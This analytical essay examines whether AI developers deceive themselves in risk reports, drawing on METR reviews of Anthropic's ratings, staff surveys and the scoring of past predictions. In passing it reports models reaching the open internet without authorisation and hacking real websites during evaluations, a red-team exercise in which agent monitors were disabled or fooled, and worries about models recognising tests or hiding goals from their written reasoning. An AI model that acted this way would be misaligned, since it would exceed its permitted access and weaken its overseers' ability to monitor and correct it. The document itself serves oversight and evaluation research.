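How people frame a decision seems to affect their honesty. In experiments reported in *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022), people misrepresented facts more when they saw a decision as a business matter than when they saw it as an ethical one. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) found that weak penalties produced less cooperation than no penalties, apparently because the penalties led people to see the decision as a business matter rather than an ethical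 one. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation might have this effect on a large developer if its staff come to treat the fine as a price.

Whether fading explains such behavior is less certain. Researchers have shown that large incentives, potential losses and power are linked to dishonesty in negotiations. The claim that these factors lead to dishonesty by hiding the ethical question from negotiators is still mostly an argument, and Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman present it as one. Some of the negotiators may have known they were acting unethically.

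### Believing that your company is the careful one

Several developers describe their work as a service to humanity. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic says it wants to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Anthropic also argues that developers focused on safety should be at the frontier because powerful AI is probably coming anyway.

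Employees can sincerely believe that the world is safer when their company leads, and this may even be true, but the belief changes how they interpret bad news. At an ordinary company, an alarming test result sets profit against safety, and an employee who notices the conflict may become suspicious of her own reasoning. To an employee who believes her company's lead makes the world safer, a delay seems to threaten safety too. The conflict then seems to disappear, so she has one less reason to double-check her reasoning.

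The mission can then justify a surprising amount of risk. Suppose staff believe that their company's lead reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by three percentage points. Any release that protects the lead and adds less than three points of risk will look worthwhile. Nobody can measure that reduction, so the estimate can easily grow whenever a model turns out more dangerous than expected.

People can also treat good intentions as evidence of safety. If they know their colleagues worry about catastrophe, they may assume someone would have noticed a serious problem. But a conscientious team that uses a weak test will still miss the danger. Being more careful than competitors doesn't show that a developer is careful enough either, since even the top-scoring safety framework, Anthropic's, earned only 34%.

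Moore and colleagues suggest why loyalty to a cause might distort private beliefs more than money does. People paid to argue for a client can tell themselves they did it for the money, and keep their own opinion. People who argue out of loyalty can't explain it that way, so they may change their beliefs to match what they have said. The same could happen to an employee who has spent years telling friends that her company is the responsible one.

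Critics of the industry are harsher. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, If Anyone Builds It's companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, blames optimism, status and familiarity with extreme risk. It argues that founders tend to overestimate their chances and that researchers have grown used to odds that would horrify a bridge engineer. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. By comparison, it says, engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

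Amodei has made his estimate public, and a company can't be hiding from itself a risk that its chief executive announces. If Anthropic is deceiving itself, it is more likely to be about something narrower, such as how safe its latest model is or how the company affects the overall odds. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests instead that some executives say such things without really feeling them, partly because talk of danger makes them sound visionary. The book presents this as a guess, and outsiders can't easily check it.

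People can also become attached to building AI for reasons other than a mission, such as wanting to take part. Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator, and that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His company xAI says it aims to understand the universe, which involves no special claim to caution. If a reputation for care makes people more willing to take risks, that effect should be weaker at xAI than at Anthropic, though curiosity and rivalry could bias xAI's judgments in other ways.

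### Shares and status

Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, which gives them a direct financial reason to hope that a model is safe to sell. Shares also make each employee's wealth depend on colleagues' decisions. In Bénabou's terms, this dependence lowers α, which makes shared denial more likely when the project is dangerous.

The financial industry provides some evidence that stakes can affect sincere beliefs. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. Bénabou also cites a study which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who privately expected a crash would hardly have risked their own savings this way. Still, these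 groups differed in more than their financial stakes, since the managers also spent every day among colleagues who believed in the boom.

The experiment by Moore and colleagues is evidence against giving money too much weight. They paid some advisers a fixed fee, some according to the sale price, and some with the prospect of future business from their client. Private valuations were biased under all three arrangements, and the type of pay made no significant difference, so serving a client was apparently enough to bias the advisers. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, competing for a few dollars. It could easily have missed a modest effect of pay, and we can learn little from it about people who stand to gain or lose millions.

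When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he promised in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or seeing its shares lose value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader replied that someone whose job might include judging whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums by finding that it isn't. Refusing shares would remove one source of bias, but salary, friendships and professional standing would remain.

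Having a financial interest does not mean someone will follow it. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI. In a discussion under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of that stake. He didn't expect this to reassure everyone. His statement is still useful evidence, because someone biased by money would be less likely to keep recommending policies that lower the value of his own stake.

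Status may matter even to employees who own no shares. A researcher at a leading company gets early access to new models, the attention of governments and the respect of peers. Concluding that the work is too dangerous would put these at risk, and might mean admitting that years of effort had done harm. Researchers have not measured how much status affects risk assessments, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of pay, since status and pay tend to rise together.

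### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about roles probably applies best to AI developers. Studies have found it in students, negotiators and professionals, and the tasks resemble writing a risk report, which also involves reading a lot of ambiguous material and judging what it shows. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article, reports that psychologists who believe the prosecution has hired them give criminal defendants higher risk scores than psychologists who believe the defense has, even when the facts are identical. AI researchers are unlikely to be immune. But most of these studies test individuals working alone, whereas a developer's draft goes through several rounds of comments, which could remove the bias or add to it.

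Bénabou's model is harder to apply. It predicts more denial among people who have few ways out, and AI researchers can usually find another job. However, quitting would protect them from a fall in the share price but not from a global catastrophe. Their rivals' decisions also affect them, so the group that shares a delusion could be the whole industry, in which case a new employer might offer little escape.

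A safety mission may also make a company more alert to risk, because constant talk of catastrophe may attract people who look for it and give them permission to raise it. The research on framing supports this to some extent, since people behave more honestly when they see a decision as an ethical one. So does the lawsuit experiment, in which students became much less biased once they had listed the weaknesses of their own case, since finding such weaknesses is a safety team's job. Anthropic's decision in August to raise its misalignment rating to "low", when its stated claims pointed to "very low", is what we would expect if its mission had this effect.

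Both views could be right about the same people, who might be unusually alert to the dangers of AI in general but too trusting of their own company's models. A developer could test this by giving employees identical evaluation results, telling half that the model is their company's and half that it is a rival's, and asking everyone how dangerous it is. If the mission makes people alert, both groups should give similarly cautious answers. If it makes them more accepting of their own company's risks, the staff who think the model is their company's should rate it as safer.

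## Checking whether a risk report's evidence supports its conclusion

Outsiders can't run experiments on a developer's staff, but they can check the reasoning in its published risk reports. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Write down the conclusion, including which models and dangers it covers.
2. List the claims that have to be true for the conclusion to follow.
3. Mark the evidence for each claim, and note any claim that has none.
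4. Ask what result would have changed the conclusion.
5. Compare the report with the previous one.

Readers often have to do the fourth step without the developer's help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but asked the company to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

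### The "very low" rating of February 2026

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and for weaker models. The rating did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, so it is not evidence that the risk from that model is very low.

The argument needs at least three claims to be true:

- Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
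- AI will not automate other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, before it automates AI research.
- A model that cannot fully automate research poses very little risk of this kind.

All the evidence in Anthropic's table bears on the first claim. For the second, Anthropic called AI research an "early proxy" for other fields without explaining why. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument. METR disputed the third claim because progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while humans only chose the direction. Anthropic also wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", then two pages later rated it "very low" because of the same limits.

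| Evidence in the report | Result | What it shows about the model's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | It still fails many difficult software tasks |
| First internal research suite (improving machine-learning code, training small models) | At or near saturation on most tasks | Very little |
| Second internal research suite (scaled-down research projects) | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 | It no longer rules out entry-level ability |
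| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic | Depends on how Anthropic ran the survey |
| Tracking the pace of model improvement | Roughly steady | Little, since Anthropic had low confidence in it |

For the second research suite, the fourth step has a clear answer. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above that threshold, and Anthropic still rated the risk "very low". This may have been reasonable, since the threshold was a matter of judgment and exceeding it doesn't demonstrate the ability. Anthropic also published the score, which is evidence against selective disclosure. But once the model had exceeded the threshold, the survey was the main evidence for the rating.

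### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks. Anthropic reported that nobody believed the model met this threshold. Staff mentioned gaps such as its inability to manage ambiguous, week-long tasks. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

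METR's May 2026 review examined the survey questions and how Anthropic had handled the replies. Five of the 16 people had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR said Anthropic's summary of the survey miscounted this missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people thought a replacement unlikely after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

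Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though some who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold. This sign of stricter scrutiny for bad news is the best evidence of motivated reasoning in the February case, but it is weak evidence because checking surprising answers is a common way to clean up survey data. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic had also disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card.

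The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level for AI research. The table with the key question had a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing a minor issue.

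METR also treated the small sample as a minor issue. If 18% of all technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even 15 clear answers of "unlikely" would not rule out a sizable minority who disagreed.

A larger sample would not help if most employees misjudge AI in the same way. METR doubted that the respondents' answers were well calibrated, partly because of a randomized trial it ran in 2025. Experienced programmers in that trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic's staff might also have overestimated AI, in which case the true risk would be lower than the survey suggested. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools.

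### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic also gave METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes, that was further evidence of a low risk. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had good reasons, left out of the report, for being confident, which makes self-deception less likely. The months of public use don't help Anthropic's case in the same way, because nobody had that evidence in February.

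The weakness of the published evidence still matters because Anthropic might use the same method on a more dangerous model. Suppose a survey like this one would be reassuring 95% of the time for a model that could not replace a researcher, and 60% of the time for one that could. A reader who initially saw a 5% chance that the model could do the job would still see a 3.2% chance after a reassuring result. These percentages are invented, but they show how a method that gives the right answer about a harmless model can be nearly useless for spotting a dangerous one.

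Developers may not be able to cite public use as evidence in future risk reports. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its top models. If outsiders can't use a model, the case for its safety has to rest on evidence from inside the company.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports show how much this outside experience can matter. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and thought the report's evidence was rigorous enough to support this. Its main reservation was that a model might pursue harmful goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, where staff could notice them. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones,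 partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's concerns.

In March 2026, METR also agreed with Anthropic's sabotage rating for Opus 4.6, despite finding weak reasoning in several places. It worried that the model might recognize when it was being tested, which would make good behavior in tests less reassuring. It knew of some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

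METR accepted a very low rating for sabotage both times, but the second time it relied more on what had happened after release. A reader who compared only the ratings would miss this change. A rating can also stay the same when the risk itself increases. In another risk assessment, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher" than for earlier models.

### A rating that went up

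Anthropic's decision in August to raise its misalignment rating to "low" is harder to explain by motivated reasoning, because a higher rating is unwelcome, but the same check applies to unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic thought its claims still supported "very low". Mowshowitz points out that one of those claims rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as somebody poisoning the training data, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so if the overall rating includes engineered misalignment, it can't be "very low". However, Anthropic used the claim to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of the main analysis. Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the risk "medium".

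Another claim was that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knew about. Doing so depends heavily on noticing bad behavior in time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

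METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives more mixed evidence about the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty evading the monitors. That conclusion depends on models needing to write down their plans, so anyone using it to support a later rating would have to show that models still need to do so.

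Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR in October 2026 and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the internal report can check whether its claims follow from the evidence it describes, but they can't easily find out what it leaves out. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any conclusions. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described METR as questioning the risk report's methodology.

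### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's July 2025 system card covers ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied more safeguards despite this lack of evidence, which a company looking for an excuse could have used to argue for fewer.

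Once OpenAI had assumed the model might be dangerous, the case for releasing it depended on whether the safeguards worked. A reader should therefore look for how often the filters missed dangerous requests, who tried to bypass the filters, and what failure rate would have stopped the release.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, set low enough that a model should cross them before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

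Crossing the alert threshold had consequences, which partly answers the question of what result would change the company's mind. But as with Anthropic's score of 0.613, once a model has crossed that threshold, a reader needs to know what other evidence shows that it is still below the critical level.

A company's safety framework should make these checks easier by stating in advance how the company will judge the evidence. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve frameworks and found that most did this poorly, with overall scores as low as 8% (Cohere). The table compares the median score in each area with the score a company could get by combining the best practices of all twelve.

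| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined score is lowest for analyzing and evaluating risks, the area that matters most for checking a rating, so developers can learn least from their peers there. All twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a reader can't tell what evidence would move a model from "very low" to "low". Companies could improve most in governance by copying one another. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so readers had no assurance from their frameworks that an independent internal team would check the argument before publication.

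## Scoring developers' past predictions about their models

To tell whether a company usually judges its models well, an outsider needs a record of the company's earlier predictions and what happened afterwards, not just a single risk report. If most of the errors made the models look safer than they were, the next "low" risk rating deserves more doubt.

### Building the record

Scoring begins with collecting statements that have a date and that events could prove wrong, and copying their exact words. *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from the technology site Intelligibberish, lists a prediction under the title "AI Agents Will Join the Workforce in 2025". But the statement it quotes, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, said only that we "may see" this happen. If no agents had joined the workforce, the prediction in the title would have been wrong, but Altman's statement would have been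 hard to fault.

A developer's score also depends on which predictions are included. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, but it can't show how often those people were right because it includes only failures. It is fairer to choose a set of documents in advance, such as every system card a company published in 2025, and score every prediction in them.

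The next step is to decide what will count as the prediction coming true, before looking at what happened. Anyone who picked the rule afterwards could make the developer look either farsighted or alarmist. For example, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, said that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. The prediction came true in 29 days if the rule is that OpenAI treats a model as High. If the rule instead requires evidence that a model meaningfully helps novices, ChatGPT agent did not settle the prediction, since OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence of this.

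The rule also needs a deadline. OpenAI wrote only "upcoming", which Axios changed to "imminent" in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). If OpenAI had taken three years to release a High model, it could still have said its prediction was correct.

After recording the outcomes, the outsider can score how accurate the predictions were and which way they erred.

### The Brier score

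When a prediction includes a probability, the Brier score measures its accuracy:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose a developer forecasts the chance that each of its next three models will cross a capability threshold.

| Model | Forecast | Did it cross? | Squared error |
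|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | Yes (1) | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | Yes (1) | 0.81 |

The errors add up to 1.46, so the Brier score is 1.46 ÷ 3, or about 0.49. Someone who knew nothing about the models and always said 50% would have scored 0.25. If the developer's probabilities had been accurate, its expected score would have been about 0.11.

For comparison, *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on one set of real-world questions, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because some events are much harder to predict than others.

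The Brier score doesn't show whether a developer overestimated or underestimated the danger. A developer that forecast 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and then saw only the first model cross the threshold would also score 0.49, but it would have overestimated the danger. Comparing the average forecast with how often the event happened shows the direction of the error. In the earlier example, the average forecast was 0.13 and the frequency was 0.67, so the developer badly underestimated how often its models would cross the threshold.

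However, three forecasts are too few to rule out bad luck. If the developer's probabilities were accurate and the three outcomes independent, at least two models would cross about 5% of the time. If the models share a training method and tend to cross together, the chance could easily be 10%. The record should still make an outsider more suspicious.

### Ten predictions from three companies

The table applies the method to ten predictions from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Several come from the companies' own announcements, including OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and Anthropic's post explaining its May 2025 safeguards. The predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, come from a weaker source, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The staff forecast about Claude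 Opus 4.6 comes from the survey that METR (2026) reviewed.

Some entries are judgments about risk or safeguards rather than forecasts, but later evidence can still count against them. The ten entries aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often any company is wrong.

| Date | Prediction | Source | Outcome | Error about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI: people could use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Possible overestimate |
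| Feb 2019 | OpenAI: some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 | OpenAI | Larger language models were available by November 2019 | None |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Intelligibberish | Can't be scored without a definition of "materially" | Not about danger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 might be capable enough to need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Anthropic | No compelling evidence of high risk by February 2026 | Possible overestimate |
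| May 2025 | Anthropic: real-time filters monitor what goes into and comes out of the model | Anthropic | Filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web | Underestimate |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High in biology | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, as a precaution | Unclear |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: catastrophic risk from misalignment is very low | The Next Web | Raised to "low" in August, when the report also covered newer models | Possible underestimate |
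| Early 2026 | Anthropic staff: Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months | METR | METR still judged the risk very low in May | Probably none |
| By March 2026 | xAI's Elon Musk: AGI by the end of 2026 | Intelligibberish | Deadline is December 31, 2026 | Open |
| By March 2026 | Anthropic: AGI by early 2027 | Intelligibberish | Not yet due | Open |

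Two of these predictions may have overestimated danger, and two seem to have underestimated it. Even if all four had erred in the same direction, that would be weak evidence of bias, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

The error about the filters is the clearest because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model was. The gap meant that readers had less reason to feel safe than they thought, though it doesn't show that anyone misused the model.

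OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would be misused is hard to score as a prediction. When OpenAI announced the text-generating model in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

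OpenAI had predicted what people could do with models like GPT-2, and by November there was some evidence that it was right. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Many people would still call the warning a false alarm. The prediction was correct if the resolution rule is whether misuse was possible, but too pessimistic if the rule is whether misuse had become common by November.

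The November evidence also couldn't cover public use of the full model, because OpenAI was only then releasing it. Any earlier misuse would mostly have involved the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. OpenAI's caution may also have prevented some of the harm it warned about, which would make an accurate warning look exaggerated.

The direction of an error also means something different for each type of prediction. A company usually benefits from believing that its model is safe, but it may also benefit from believing that the model is powerful. Intelligibberish calls executives' predicted dates for AGI marketing, since bold dates attract headlines and investment. A company could therefore overestimate both its models' capabilities and their safety. If a scorer added these errors together, they might cancel out and make a biased company look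 unbiased. Keeping separate records for capabilities, dangers and safeguards is better.

### The evidence gap after May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which added protections against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these protections, but its policy at the time required them unless the company could establish that the model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic described the step as "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

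When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that a model in the near future might need the stronger safeguards. That warning looks accurate if judged by whether Anthropic adopted them, but the company controlled that outcome. It is less clear whether Claude Opus 4 was actually dangerous. In February 2026, more than nine months later, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a lot of work that included a well-resourced randomized trial. It also hadn't been able to make a good enough case that the risk was low.

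Part of the difficulty is that knowing about biology is different from being able to do it. In some of its trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without help from Claude. Such a trial can test whether a model improves a plan, but not whether a novice could carry it out.

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus (METR, 2026). Some could use AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. There was reason to expect a large effect from AI access, because OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

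Only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. AI showed signs of helping with individual steps. The novices may also have used it poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model spot problems.

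The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
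| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All of these medians were too high, and the virologists' were furthest off. The groups were small, so the differences between them are noisy. Still, the forecasts suggest that a developer could have overestimated this danger in 2025 without being unusually fearful or wanting publicity, since independent experts made the same error.

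A precautionary decision can also be right when the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $20 million in damage. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A company that adopts them for models with a 10% chance of being dangerous will be making a good decision each time, even though about nine in ten of those models won't need them. Scoring each decision as a prediction of danger would count the company as wrong about 90% of the time. To score such a decision fairly, an outsider needs to know the probability behind it, and Anthropic didn't publish one.

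The gap may have narrowed for later models. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. That fits Anthropic's earlier warning that stronger models would need more protection. But this is the company's own judgment, and it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold a year earlier.

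### How programmers misjudged their own speed

METR doubted Anthropic's staff survey partly because programmers in METR's own 2025 randomized trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

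The researchers measured the effect as

effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

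The machine-learning experts included people who worked at frontier AI companies. They had detailed information about the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were less accurate than the programmers'. The programmers barely changed their estimates after completing the tasks, which may be because people who finish a task with AI don't see how long it would have taken without it.

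The programmers made these errors without a company's risk rating to defend, so similar errors by a developer's staff would not, on their own, show self-deception. Such errors also wouldn't necessarily favor the company's safety case, since staff who overestimate AI make a model seem more dangerous.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR began a second study with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning programmers' time on tasks by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and the new programmers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

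Those figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from joining. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

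People's own estimates had become much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast. They also estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and would raise it to 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2027 figure is a dated prediction, but asking the same people again that year would only test whether their later impressions matched their earlier ones. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. Outside forecasters have also had trouble predicting these gains. The AI Futures Project, for example, overestimated how much AI would speed up work in 2025.

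Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Together with these trials, this suggests that people underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests but overestimated how much those improvements would help in a laboratory or a large software project. The accuracy of a developer's test-score forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts real-world harm.

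### What limits the scores

None of the ten predictions in the table came with a published probability, so none has a Brier score. A scorer could convert the words into probabilities, but the score would depend heavily on the conversion. If the predicted event happens, reading "we expect" as 60% gives a squared error of 0.16, while reading it as 90% gives 0.01, a sixteenfold difference.

Predictions about catastrophes are hard to score because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and another at 0.01%. If nothing happens, both will have almost perfect Brier scores, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Some claims are too dangerous to test. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic judged the model unable to replace the specialized expertise needed to design and deploy a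 novel chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can check this by letting a team try to make and use such a weapon with the model's help. Scorers have to rely on predictions about smaller, safer matters, such as test results or how often a safeguard will fail.

Even then, scoring requires many predictions. If events a company puts at 10% really happen 20% of the time, it would take about 36 independent forecasts for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. No developer releases enough major models to reach that number quickly by forecasting only whether each will cross a threshold. Forecasting individual test results would be faster, but results from the same model tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

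Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how well calibrated AI developers' predictions about their own models are. The closest project may be the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. But it surveys individuals about AI in general, and a company's official risk judgments may differ from its employees' survey answers.

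The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, is a simple example of public scoring. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions have no probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether 48% fully correct is a good result, which depends on how likely the predicted events were.

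A developer could do better with little effort. Before testing a model, staff could write down a probability for each important result and give the list to an outside reviewer, who would publish the scores later. This would keep sensitive details private and prevent anyone from changing the forecasts afterwards. The percentages that METR wanted Anthropic to collect in its staff survey could serve the same purpose. The reviewer could then compare forecasts from the risk report's writers with those from colleagues not involved in it. If the writers consistently expected less danger than their colleagues and were less accurate, that would be much better evidence of bias than anything in the table of ten.

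## Examining changes to safety thresholds and commitments

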